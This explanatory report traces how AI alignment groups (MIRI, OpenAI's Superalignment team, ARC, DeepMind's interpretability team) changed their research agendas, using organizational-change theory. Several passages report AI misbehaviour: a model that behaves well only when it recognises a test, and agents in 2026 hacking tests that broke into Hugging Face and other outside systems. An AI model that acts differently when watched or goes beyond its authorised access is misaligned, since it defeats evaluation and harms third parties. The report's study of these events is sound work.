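Some of the disagreement remains. Gersick held that fundamental change can't happen piecemeal, but Mission Church and the slower half of Wischnevsky and Damanpour's banks are evidence that it sometimes does. The studies of computer businesses and of Zeta can't settle the question, because they don't establish that any of the organizations replaced its strategic orientation. They do show that an organization can change a great deal while keeping its strategic orientation, more than the word "convergent" suggests.

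Piecemeal change probably succeeds more often when an organization's choices depend less on one another. In Uotila's simulation, small steps were enough where choices were independent, provided that organizations took them quickly, but not where many choices interacted. Fast product cycles may therefore have helped Cruising and Titan keep up with a changing market, but they may not be enough to move a tightly interdependent organization to a wholly different design. That shift would require either a sudden break or, as in the ambidextrous version of Harrow, a second design that managers build separately and let grow.

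## How has the Machine Intelligence Research Institute changed its research agenda?

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend, and to detect when they do not. A group that does this work has no sales figures to show that its approach has stopped working, and its most important results may be years away. The punctuated equilibrium model still predicts that the group, like a minicomputer maker, will refine one approach for years and then replace it quickly.

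The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, is a useful case for checking the punctuated equilibrium model. It has changed course several times since its founding in 2000, and its leaders usually published their decisions and the reasons for them. Researchers who work from company records mostly have to guess at the reasons.

A research agenda is the problem a group works on, its methods, and its account of why the work should help. That covers only two of the five domains of strategic orientation, but the other three have equivalents in a research group too:

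- core beliefs become the group's problem and its *theory of impact*, meaning its account of how the work would do any good;
- products, markets and technology become its methods and outputs, including the audience it writes for;
- the distribution of power becomes who decides what the group works on, whatever their titles;
- structure becomes its teams and the kinds of people it hires;
- control systems become the ways it reviews projects and drops them.

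### From building advanced AI to making it safe

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins to speed up the arrival of AI smarter than humans. According to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024), by the institute's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, this aim rested on the assumption that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that the assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute shifted its focus to AI safety.

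Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, dates his change of mind to late 2002 and remembers it as sudden, brought on by doubts he had never spoken aloud. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, had already described the design features that a benevolent AI would need, but he then treated safety as something to build into a system he still intended to make. He later wrote that he had noticed the problem by 2001 and carried on anyway, partly because an AI researcher who admits "I'm not ready to write code" loses standing. This concern about standing is a good example of Gersick's motivational barrier.

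The institute reversed its purpose under the same founder, and he doesn't mention a shortage of money or any other outside crisis. His essay is weaker evidence about the pace of the change, because he wrote it six years later, and people tend to remember the day they changed their minds better than the doubts that led up to it.

Bourgon describes roughly 2006 to 2012 as another phase, in which the institute mainly tried to build communities that would take such risks seriously and reason well about them. It did much of its outreach through an annual conference, the Singularity Summit.

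### The mathematical turn of 2013

MIRI (2013) announced the next change in April 2013. It would stop running the Summit and training in rational thinking, and do only research. The training had become a separate organization, Singularity University had acquired the Summit, and the institute had dropped its old name, the Singularity Institute. Its research would concentrate on mathematical problems in what it called Friendly AI, and it would put less effort into outreach.

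Groups at Oxford and Cambridge had begun similar outreach and had more prestige than the institute could match. Few people could do good work on AI strategy, but any mathematician with the right background could take up a clearly stated problem, whether or not they thought it socially important. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers commented on a draft result within hours of the institute posting it on its blog.

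The announcement attributes these decisions to planning sessions held between January and March 2013, with advice from more than 20 outsiders. But according to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, the institute provisionally decided to cut outreach in mid-2012, when it began negotiating the sale of the Summit, and would have kept running the conference if the deal had fallen through. In November, four people held a first mathematical workshop, which went surprisingly well, and the sale closed in December. The change therefore took about nine months, and the buyer's offer and the experimental workshop had both influenced it before the planning sessions began.

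The change affected most of the institute's work. In its review, MIRI reported that it had produced about as much public research on Friendly AI in 2013 as in all earlier years combined. It also chose to use small workshops, which cost about $5,000 each, to test ideas about how to produce research before it committed to hiring.

Luke Muehlhauser was executive director at the time, and had been since 2011 according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a wiki page by outsiders. The change therefore came a year or two after a new leader arrived. It did not follow a crisis, since the institute reported that it had largely achieved the short-term goals of its 2011 plan. Muehlhauser did not set the course alone. In an October 2013 conversation published in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy*, Yudkowsky sets out the mission and strategy, and describes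 Muehlhauser, Bourgon and another colleague as running the administration and the workshops.

The period that followed looks convergent. In *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), MIRI promised to continue along the same path, with more confidence than before. That year it also published its first formal research agenda, Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, which listed problems such as how a system should assign probabilities to mathematical claims it has not yet proved, and how it should make decisions.

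### A new director and a slow move to unpublished research

In May 2015 Muehlhauser left for the charity evaluator GiveWell and Nate Soares replaced him (Krakovna, 2015, *MIRI's New Executive Director*). Soares had written most of the mathematical agenda, according to MIRI's *Our Team*. His appointment resembles the one at Harrow Instruments, where the chief designer succeeded the founder and kept her policies.

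MIRI then changed its agenda in steps. In 2016, it announced that half of its team would work on a second agenda, about advanced machine learning systems. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* reported that senior staff now thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work, was more likely to arrive soon. This was partly because the program AlphaGo had beaten the best human Go players without any great conceptual advance. MIRI therefore planned to spend the year on exploratory ideas, keep them private at least until late 2017, and decide in the autumn how much effort they deserved. Staff said they had already been moving in this direction.

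The same document shows that the institute reviewed its projects by forecasting progress in five research areas on a scale from 1 to 5 and later rating the progress it had made. Five of the ten forecasts for 2015 and 2016 matched its later ratings exactly. In the area it called error tolerance, the institute forecast a 3 in both years but recorded a 1 in both, and it lowered its forecast for 2017 to 1. These reviews were a kind of control system, although the institute rated its own progress.

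MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) described the new directions in general terms. Researchers were writing software, much of it in the programming language Haskell, to test their ideas. They hoped to find an alternative to gradient descent, which trains neural networks through many small adjustments that reduce error, because they thought the systems it produces are too opaque to make safe. The institute would also keep most results internal unless it had a specific reason to release them. Some results might help others build dangerous AI, and researchers reported thinking more freely when they didn't have to worry about this with every idea. The institute expected secrecy to make recruitment and fundraising harder and to reduce outside criticism.

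It is debatable whether this was a new course. Soares, the update's named author, called the work "quite contiguous" with the older agenda, which continued in parallel. Both aimed to clear up basic confusions about intelligence and goals. But the institute now wanted experienced engineers as well as an unusual kind of mathematician. MIRI's *2017 in Review* (2018) reported that hiring for the new work was much easier, and the *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017) described plans to hire about ten research staff in two years. The institute's outputs and exposure to outside review had also changed.

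If this was a transformation, it was a gradual one. Benya Fallenstein, Soares's co-author on the mathematical agenda, had begun the predecessor of the new work about three years earlier, and at least one of the new directions drew heavily on ideas that Soares had been considering in 2015. Soares took charge that year, so the change might also be a delayed effect of the succession.

### A failure without a new course

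In *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), MIRI announced that the new directions would no longer be its leaders' main effort. A year earlier the institute had claimed "steady progress" on them, though with disappointing concrete results. Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left in it. He didn't know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the problem or a flaw in the theory. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the work and others moved to different experiments.

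The institute had enough money. In 2020 it expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million, over four times its 2016 budget, and it received $4.38 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy. It skipped its winter fundraiser because its plans were unsettled. A firm whose main product had failed would have seen its sales fall, but the evidence that the institute's research had failed was the judgement of its own senior staff. Since most of the work was unpublished, few outsiders could have reached that judgement sooner or disputed it.

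The institute had no replacement ready, but it listed three possibilities: host a wider variety of approaches, explore for a while and then commit to an entirely new one, or carry the old ideas forward in another form. According to Bourgon, it spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans, supporting its older programmes on a smaller scale, and explaining publicly why it thought the outlook was so bad. Gersick's claim that failure can create energy for change without providing a direction fits those two years well.

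### The move to policy and public communication

Events outside the institute prompted the new direction. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 impressed some of its staff more than they had expected, and made them doubt even more that alignment research could succeed in time. The public and policymakers also took warnings about extinction more seriously than staff had predicted. In March 2023 the magazine *TIME* published Yudkowsky's call for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, and the article was the site's most visited page for a week. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

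Bourgon writes that the institute therefore adopted three objectives in 2023. It would seek an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, explain its views to a broad audience, and continue some research, which would probably rank below the other two. He published this in January 2024, but *Announcing MIRI's new CEO and leadership team* had already said in October 2023 that technical research was no longer the top priority. Five years earlier, the institute had described its purpose as research progress alone and left outreach to others.

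The October announcement also described a new leadership structure. Bourgon had become chief executive on a trial basis in February 2023 and officially in June. Soares became president, Yudkowsky became chair of the board, and two new senior managers took charge of research and communications. MIRI explained that Soares, Yudkowsky and Bourgon disagreed about which technical research was most promising, so the board gave each of them a separate budget for it. This could change how projects end, because any one of the three can keep funding work that the others have given up on. In 2020, MIRI moved away from a programme because two leaders had lost hope in it.

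One staff member disagreed with the new priorities, arguing in a note to Bourgon's post that the institute's greater advantage in the medium to long term was still research, and that it should do more technical work to help regulators set safety standards.

MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) called the change a "major shift in focus", and the institute then built an organization around it. In December, MIRI (2024) reported several new teams and just over two years of financial reserves. Its technical governance team released a research agenda around May 2025, listed on the EA Forum's page about MIRI as *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. A commenter on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* asked why a rational donor should choose MIRI over other organizations in the field.

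MIRI has kept to this course since then. Its page on Malo Bourgon still listed him as chief executive in August 2026. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, he also sits on a committee on AI and nuclear command systems, a subject far from MIRI's mathematical work of 2014.

### How many of these turns were reorientations?

Judged by whether strategy, power, structure and control systems changed together and quickly, the turns at MIRI qualify to different degrees.

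| Turn | Domains that changed | Time taken | Nearest change of leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| To safety, around 2003 | Problem and theory of impact; methods | Months, or about two years counting from *Creating Friendly AI* | None |
| To mathematics, 2013 | Theory of impact; methods and outputs; structure; probably review | About nine months | Muehlhauser, one to two years before |
| To unpublished research, 2017–18 | Methods and outputs; kinds of staff; review | Two to three years | Soares, about two years before |
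| Away from that research, 2020 | Main line of research; some staff | About a year | None |
| To policy and communication, 2023 | Theory of impact; methods and outputs; structure; review; power in part | About a year, or three counting from 2020 | Bourgon, during the turn |

The changes of 2013 and 2023 come closest to the model's revolutionary transformation. Both were quick and affected most domains of the institute's activity, but neither clearly moved power to a different group. Yudkowsky had great influence before and after each change. In 2023 the institute said it was making him chair of the board to reflect the "de facto reality" of his influence over its strategy.

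How long the shift to policy took again depends on when it began. If it began with the TIME article, it took less than a year. If it began when the leaders lost hope in their research, it took about three years, and the institute had no settled strategy for most of that time. The 1985 theory, in which a new orientation replaces an old one, does little to account for such gaps, whereas MIRI gave up its main line of work in 2020 and spent two years without a replacement.

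### Did a new leader make the last turn?

The dates seem to support Tushman and Romanelli. The institute got a new chief executive, Bourgon, and a new strategy in the same year, and announced them together. Bourgon also gained real authority, since the announcement describes him taking on "a lot more decision-making".

But Bourgon had joined MIRI in 2012 and become its chief operating officer and second-in-command in 2016 (MIRI, 2016), seven years before he took the top post. Soares had passed staff management and other administrative work to him by 2017, and called the 2023 change "in large part an enshrinement of the status quo".

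The reasons for the new strategy also came before Bourgon's appointment. Soares and Yudkowsky, who were both on the board, lost hope in their own research in 2020. Yudkowsky was already publicly arguing for a halt in February and March 2023, when Bourgon was still in a trial period and not on the board. Soares explained that new social and political possibilities had opened up and that Bourgon was better placed than he was to use them. As in other cases of succession, the timing alone does not seem enough to show that the new leader caused the change.

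Most likely, the same people made the change after more than two years of reassessment, then gave the top job to a colleague who suited it. Bourgon may still have affected how far the change went. Soares admitted that morale had been low and that he had seen few hopeful paths in recent years, and a discouraged director might have moved into policy work more slowly.

The timing of leadership changes is weak evidence that new leaders caused the institute's turns, because it changed course so often. Muehlhauser, Soares and Bourgon took over in 2011, 2015 and 2023, and a turn followed within two years each time. But if the turns date from 2003, 2006, 2013, 2017, 2020 and 2023, then 18 of the 24 years from 2001 to 2024 had a turn in the same year or the next two. A succession at a random date would precede a turn 75 per cent of the time. The wiki timeline also lists Michael Vassar as president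 from 2009, with no turn in the next two years. Counting him, three of four successions preceded a turn, which is the rate expected by chance.

### An insiders' history

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the people who made the decisions. They were writing for donors, potential recruits and fellow researchers, so they had reason to present each change as a considered response to events. They were often frank about failure, and the 2020 statement is unusually blunt, but their account of the causes may still be inaccurate.

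The later summaries also make the history look more abrupt than the earlier documents do. Bourgon's 2024 account divides the history into phases with clear boundaries at 2013 and 2017. But the review of 2013 dates part of that year's turn to mid-2012, and the 2018 update stresses how closely the new directions followed from the old ones. A researcher who relied on Bourgon's summary would find more bursts of change than one who read the posts in order.

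Outsiders can't check the most important judgement in this history, that the research begun in 2017 had failed, because the institute never published most of that research. The work may have reached a dead end, or the institute's leaders may have lost patience with it as AI advanced faster than they had expected. Soares said the pace of the work was part of why he lost hope.

MIRI is also an unusual organization to generalize from. Its leaders say they want to discard any strategy that proves wrong, so it may have less inertia than most research groups. It is small enough for two people's doubts to end a multimillion-dollar programme. And Yudkowsky has been there from the start, so MIRI has never changed course without him.

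## Do other alignment research groups change course through new leaders, crises or research results?

Yudkowsky has never left MIRI, so its history can't show what happens to a research agenda when a founder leaves. Nor has a published experiment undercut the group's main technique. Other alignment groups have lost leaders or had disappointing results. OpenAI's best-known alignment team lost both its leaders within days in May 2024, a month after the Alignment Research Center lost its founder to the US government. A team at Google DeepMind kept its leader but got poor results from the technique it had spent much of the previous year on.

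### OpenAI closes a team and its agenda moves

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in *Introducing Superalignment* on 5 July 2023. The company gave the team four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20 per cent of the computing power OpenAI had secured by that date. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who already ran the company's alignment research, led the team.

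The research mostly carried on after the launch, although the launch looked like a new beginning. According to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), Leike's earlier team had worked on training AI systems with human feedback, and on training them to help people evaluate AI and to do alignment research. Most of its members joined the new team. OpenAI had changed the group's size, status and budget. By the 1985 definitions, that is convergent change, much like Harrow Instruments building a second workshop.

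OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike resigned in the same week, and OpenAI then confirmed that it had disbanded the team and that other research efforts would absorb its work, Quartz reported. From these dates alone, the two resignations would seem to have ended the agenda.

Leike placed the cause earlier. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its core priorities "for quite some time", and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune (2024)). A few days later, Fortune (2024) reported that the company had never delivered the promised computing power. Relations at the top were also strained. In November 2023, Sutskever had taken part in the board's short-lived dismissal of the chief executive, Sam Altman. If the company's priorities had already shifted by the spring, the resignations were a late stage of the change, not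 its cause. However, Leike was a party to the dispute, and the company may have seen events differently.

Before the end of May, OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee, led by Altman, to make recommendations on critical safety decisions in all its projects (Fortune (2024)). The committee changed who reviewed the work but did not do research itself. By late August at least eight more researchers had left, including cofounder John Schulman, according to Fortune (2024). In October, Miles Brundage, who advised the company on policy, announced that he was leaving and that OpenAI was breaking up his AGI Readiness team as well.

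By the end of the month, Leike had joined Anthropic, a rival developer, where he said his new team would study how to supervise AI systems on tasks that people can't easily check and how to automate alignment research. Both continue lines of work from his first team at OpenAI. The 2024 upheaval at OpenAI thus moved his research agenda to a new employer but did not end it.

Superalignment also resembles the separate exploratory unit that O'Reilly and Tushman recommend. Such a unit needs senior managers to protect its resources, and evidence from Leike and Fortune suggests that this protection failed for Superalignment.

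### The Alignment Research Center outlasts its founder's absence

Paul Christiano ran alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, according to the OpenAI Foundation, and then founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit. ARC looks for mathematical explanations of why neural networks behave as they do. For a time it also housed ARC Evals, which tested whether AI systems could do dangerous things such as carry out a plan to gain power.

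ARC Evals had its own leader, Beth Barnes, and worked largely apart from ARC's theorists. In 2023 it announced that it would become an independent nonprofit, and it took the name METR. Formally, ARC lost a team and a whole line of work, so two domains changed within months, but both groups kept doing what they had been doing. Of all the cases in this field, this one is closest to Eldredge and Gould's account of new species, in which a small offshoot becomes independent while the parent population stays much the same.

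METR later made its president the executive director and moved its founder, Barnes, to head of research, according to its blog. A list of chief executives would show this as a succession, although Barnes still directed the research.

Christiano left the Alignment Research Center (ARC) for government in April 2024, when the US Commerce Secretary made him head of AI safety at the new US AI Safety Institute (Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Announces New Leadership of US AI Safety Institute* (2024)). Jacob Hilton, a mathematician who had also worked at OpenAI, served as ARC's executive director (MATS's *Jacob Hilton*). ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes a "re-orientation around a more specific goal" in 2025. A researcher who looks for changes within two years of a succession would count this re-orientation.

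ARC's new goal is to beat random sampling. Suppose a developer wants to know how often a model would do something catastrophic. Running it on random inputs and counting the catastrophes is impractical if they happen once in 10¹⁸ runs. But someone who understood the network's structure might be able to show that a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each of which holds once in a million runs. About three million runs would then be enough to estimate the three probabilities, which multiply to 10⁻¹⁸. ARC hopes to write an algorithm that makes this kind of estimate from a formal explanation of the network, possibly as long as the network itself, because it doesn't expect people to understand networks in this way.

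This goal provides a pass mark. If the output of a network has variance *V*, then averaging *n* random runs gives an expected squared error of

*V* / *n*

ARC wants a method that takes no more computing time than those *n* runs and has an error at least as small. For a network that answers yes and no about equally often, *V* is 0.25, so a method given the computing time of 10,000 runs must come within about half a percentage point of the true rate. It must also make its estimate by reasoning from the network's structure, without assuming that inputs it has not tried resemble those it has. ARC has no formal definition of this requirement, though its researchers say they agree well enough on what counts.

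Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a later account by one of its researchers, describes a technical agenda that developed "quite a bit" over about 15 months but kept some older ideas. The idea of matching sampling was about a year old when the account was written, but it descends from much older work on heuristic estimates. The belief that any surprising behaviour in a network must have a structural explanation is among the oldest parts of the programme. One earlier aim, to detect when a model produces a good answer for the wrong reasons, was "mostly on the back burner" because nobody had managed to turn it into a precise conjecture.

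So ARC kept its problem and its theory of impact but changed its methods, its order of priorities and its way of judging progress. That is less than a reorientation in Tushman and Romanelli's sense, although ARC used the word itself. Hilton may have contributed to the change, but he was already a researcher there and shared its aims, like the chief designer who succeeded Harrow's founder. Christiano, ARC's founder, has since returned as executive director, and he still says ARC is developing methods for analysing neural networks from the inside. If the 2025 goal had broken with his plan, his return would have been a natural time to undo it.

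The Alignment Research Center (ARC) expects to keep working on similar theoretical problems until it grows more pessimistic about solving them or becomes large enough to branch out. Neither condition involves a change of leadership.

### Google DeepMind's interpretability team gives up its main technique

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has a team that works on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what computations a neural network has learned. According to a Google DeepMind progress report, the team's two main goals in 2024 were to scale up sparse autoencoders and to study their basic science.

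A sparse autoencoder is a simpler network trained on the inner workings of a language model. At each step, the language model represents a text as a long list of numbers, each of which may reflect many concepts at once. The autoencoder rewrites this list as a combination of a few items from a much larger dictionary. Researchers hoped that each item, called a latent, would match one concept a person could name, such as "this request is harmful".

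By early 2025 the team wanted to know whether the method was useful, and it chose a test on which it expected sparse autoencoders to do well. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect users' harmful requests even when the wording disguised them. They trained the detectors on about 4,000 requests and tested them on 3,850 of a different kind, including disguises that were not in the training data. They compared the autoencoders with a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the numbers inside the model, using learned weights, and checks the total against a threshold. They expected a detector built from a few meaningful autoencoder latents to be less likely than a probe to rely on accidental patterns in the training examples.

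| Detector | Fits the training requests? | Result on the new kinds of request |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the model's full internal state | Yes | Nearly perfect |
| One latent from a sparse autoencoder | No | Much worse |
| About 20 latents | Yes | Clearly worse than the linear probe |
| Latents retrained on chat conversations | Yes, with enough latents | Closed about half of the gap |

The simple probe outperformed the sparse autoencoders where they should have had an advantage. Smith and colleagues found the results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". They changed course because other projects had also reported poor results, and announced that they would put sparse autoencoder research aside for now.

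Some of that outside evidence was not fully independent. Smith and colleagues relied partly on *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which found that ordinary methods matched sparse autoencoders on several tasks where these had looked promising. Its authors include Senthooran Rajamanoharan, who helped lead the DeepMind experiment, and Neel Nanda, who runs the DeepMind team. Both groups may have been right, but some of the same people worked on both studies.

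The change later extended beyond one technique. In July 2025 Nanda told the interviewer Wiblin that he had moved away from hoping to reverse-engineer AI models completely. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Nanda posted on 3 December 2025, describes what the team called a strategic pivot over the past year. It would work directly on problems that bear on the safety of advanced AI, start with the simplest method available, and judge itself on tasks with measurable results. The team said this was no longer mechanistic interpretability.

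A group's review system can hide the decline of its agenda as well as reveal it. According to the account, the team measured progress in 2024 by how faithfully a sparse autoencoder reproduced a model's internal state for a given number of active latents. That score kept improving, but nobody knew what error would be small enough to be useful, and the team felt that in six months it had learned little about whether the method worked. Harrow's managers, who judged performance by measurement error and returned goods, could likewise have watched their figures improve while universities stopped buying balances.

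The new rules replaced that score with a *proxy task* for each project, such as finding the hidden goal that other researchers have trained into a model. The team aims to limit open-ended exploration to two weeks before it looks for a task that can confirm the findings.

Outside events also influenced the shift. AI models had begun to show new kinds of behaviour, which gave the team new things to study. In Anthropic's alignment tests, the rate of misbehaviour fell to 0 per cent for its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, apparently because the model could tell a test from ordinary use. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a pattern associated with this recognition from the model's internal state, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. They had found the pattern with a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. Nanda's team took this as an example of the work it now wanted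 to do.

At least three domains changed at DeepMind in about a year under the same leader: the theory of impact, the methods and the way the team reviews projects. By that measure, the change was as deep as MIRI's in 2013. The December statement read alone suggests a single decision, but the team first ran a test, then set one technique aside "for the moment", and later announced a new general approach.

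### Two groups get bad news and respond differently

The same research result doesn't always lead to the same decision, which complicates any account in which results set a group's course. ARC's experience is an example. *Low probability estimation*, a summary of a talk by Hilton, reports that his team compared methods for estimating how rarely a small language model would produce a given output. Some methods used the model's internals, which is ARC's whole approach, and others only observed its behaviour. The best method only observed behaviour, although the methods that used internals still beat plain random sampling.

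DeepMind's team had also found that its favoured method performed worse than a simpler one. It dropped the method and looked for problems that simple methods could solve. ARC kept its method and moved to simpler networks with random weights, where it could make theoretical progress.

Both decisions are defensible, given how each group judges its work. Smith and colleagues argued that if sparse autoencoders were eventually going to help with ambitious goals, they should already make something new possible. ARC rejects an algorithm if its researchers can think of any plausible way it would eventually break down, and it accepts that this may rule out methods that work well on real models. By that standard, a method's success today is weak evidence, since it may fail on a more capable system. Whether a poor result leads a group to change course therefore depends on what the group counts as evidence,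 just as Pala and Vennix's managers had to perceive a misfit before they acted on it.

In 2025 both groups began to require that their work beat a baseline. ARC used random sampling, and DeepMind used simple methods such as probes. ARC had changed its leader shortly before and DeepMind's team had not, so this kind of change does not require a new leader. The cause may be something common to both, such as growing impatience in the field with research that has no clear test.

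### Closures, lost grants and runaway agents

The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford had the same director, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, from its founding in 2005 until it closed in April 2024. According to its closing statement, the university's Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's fundraising and hiring in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The institute's researchers had to continue their work elsewhere or give it up, so the case is better evidence of a host institution's power than of inertia. Because the institute closed instead of changing course, there is no reorientation to count, as with a firm that fails before it finishes changing.

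Losing funding seems likely to make a nonprofit change course. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose charitable foundation had made grants for AI safety, collapsed suddenly in November 2022. ARC returned $1.25 million to the foundation on ethical grounds, according to Longterm Wiki, a secondary source. But ARC got most of its funding from Open Philanthropy, and it continued its theoretical agenda. Groups that had relied on FTX for most of their budget would be more informative, though some may have shrunk, closed or never opened, which makes them hard to trace.

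In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The same summer, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three outside organizations during badly configured tests.

The companies' first responses concerned safeguards. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI described a two-week pause in part of its training and a longer hold on its largest planned run. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside tests of hacking ability and paused riskier training environments for several weeks. These measures stop or slow particular activities but don't settle what the companies' alignment researchers should study. Californian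 hospitals also reacted to new rules by cutting back first, and they added services only years later. Staw's theory of rigidity under threat would predict tighter control too, though any careful manager would stop a dangerous experiment anyway.

Governance also changed in 2026, when the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, appointed Christiano to its board and its Safety and Security Committee. The announcement cites the rapid advance of AI and does not mention the break-ins, and a board seat affects oversight of research more than the research itself. The Hugging Face attack is only months old, so it is too early to say that the incidents did not change research agendas. DeepMind's team took about a year to move from a disappointing test to a new general approach, and MIRI took two or three years to move to unpublished research.

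### What changed, and in what order

| Case | Domains that changed | Time taken | Likely trigger | Order of events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI forms Superalignment, 2023 | Structure and resources; methods largely continued | Sudden | The company's decision to expand existing work | Leike leads the earlier team, then co-leads the larger one |
| ARC separates from its evaluations team, 2023 | Structure; ARC's range of outputs | Months | A planned end to incubation | Plan, separation, then the founder's departure |
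| OpenAI dissolves Superalignment, 2024 | Structure; who decides; review | Days, or about six months from the board crisis | Dispute over priorities | Board crisis, dispute, resignations, closure, new committee |
| Future of Humanity Institute closes, 2024 | The organization ends | About four years | Decisions by its university | Hiring freeze, expiry of contracts, closure |
| ARC adopts a narrower goal, 2025 | Methods; review | About a year | Unclear; technical progress or the new director | Founder leaves, new goal, founder returns |
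| DeepMind team drops its main technique, 2025 | Theory of impact; methods; review | About a year | Research results | Test, poor result, technique set aside, wider change |

DeepMind made the deepest change of agenda in the table, and it did so without a new leader. In two cases a leader left before the change. OpenAI closed the team and moved its work to other research groups, while at ARC a successor refined the founder's programme. Neither case fits the pattern that *Convergence and Upheaval* described in firms, in which an outsider arrives, sees what insiders missed and replaces the old course.

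### How often would a new leader turn up by chance?

Even if new leaders had no influence on research agendas, some changes would follow a succession by luck. Suppose a group gets a new leader once every four years on average, at random times. The chance that a window of *w* years contains at least one succession is

1 − e^(−*w*/4)

If leaders change at random times, on average every four years, the chance that a new leader arrived in the two years before any given date is 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39 per cent. If leaders changed exactly every four years, it would be 50 per cent. With random timing, a study that found new leaders before 39 per cent of changes of course would therefore show no link between the two.

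The problem gets worse when a theory allows several triggers. Suppose crises and surprising research results also each occur once every four years on average, independently of each other and of successions.

| Length of window before the change | Chance of a new leader | Chance of a new leader, a crisis or a surprising result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 22% | 53% |
| 2 years | 39% | 78% |
| 3 years | 53% | 89% |
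| 4 years | 63% | 95% |

A historian who allows a window of three or four years could find an apparent trigger for almost any change, even one that had none. A laboratory that runs experiments every week probably produces research results more often than this, so the real figures could be even higher.

If six changes had nothing to do with leaders, there would still be about a 76 per cent chance that two or more of them followed a succession within two years. The table of cases shows two that followed a leader's departure, so the count alone is no evidence that departures matter.

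Other evidence can be more informative than the count. Smith and colleagues had said they would stay interested in sparse autoencoders if these beat the simpler method or at least came close in a different way, and they published the failure together with the decision. They would plausibly have continued if the test had gone the other way. Leike cited a dispute that began before he resigned. These are still the participants' own accounts, but each describes a mechanism, and an outsider could check some of the details, such as how much computing power Superalignment received.

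The accounts are also individual histories. They don't include counts of how often alignment groups change course, or comparisons between groups that changed and similar ones that had the same shock but carried on. People remember these cases partly because something dramatic happened, so closures, resignations and public reversals are more likely to be included than gradual changes in a research agenda.

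### Why research groups may not behave like firms

The companies studied by Romanelli and Tushman and by Wischnevsky and Damanpour had factories or branches, and customers who would notice a change. An alignment group may be a few people with computers and a grant. Such a group has fewer obligations, which are Gersick's third barrier to change. DeepMind's team could set aside its main technique without breaking a contract or closing a plant.

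Researchers' freedom to leave may matter more. Greenwood and Hinings expected a divided organization to change slowly, but in a research group the losing side can leave and pursue its agenda elsewhere. Suppose four of ten researchers working on one approach come to prefer another and leave to found their own group. The count of transformations would be zero because neither group has changed its agenda, even though 40 per cent of the researchers have changed what they work on.

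In several of these cases, people or projects moved to a different organization. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI and then founded ARC, METR grew out of ARC, and Leike took his programme from OpenAI to Anthropic. Population ecology, which emphasizes the founding and closing of organizations, may describe alignment research better than Tushman and Romanelli's punctuated equilibrium model, even if their model describes some individual groups well.

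People often join a small group because they believe in its agenda, and those who stop believing in it tend to leave. The members who stay therefore agree with one another more than a bank's staff do, and hold more firmly to their course. This helps explain why ARC kept its direction when its founder left for a while, since his colleagues had chosen to work on the same problem. Such a group may also take longer to recognize that an approach has failed, because the people most likely to notice have left.

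Founders have an unusual influence in alignment research groups, but they seldom control all the resources. Superalignment needed computing power that the rest of OpenAI also wanted, and the Future of Humanity Institute needed its faculty's permission to hire. In the minicomputer study, each organization was a whole firm whose board could choose and fund a new course. A team inside a company or university may be ready to change but lack the authority, or its host may impose a change it doesn't want.

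The same few people also appear in several of these histories. Hilton worked at OpenAI before ARC. Christiano has worked at OpenAI, at ARC and in government, and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Two groups that change in the same year may be responding to a conversation between their members. Five groups with overlapping staff and shared funders provide less evidence than five unconnected firms would.
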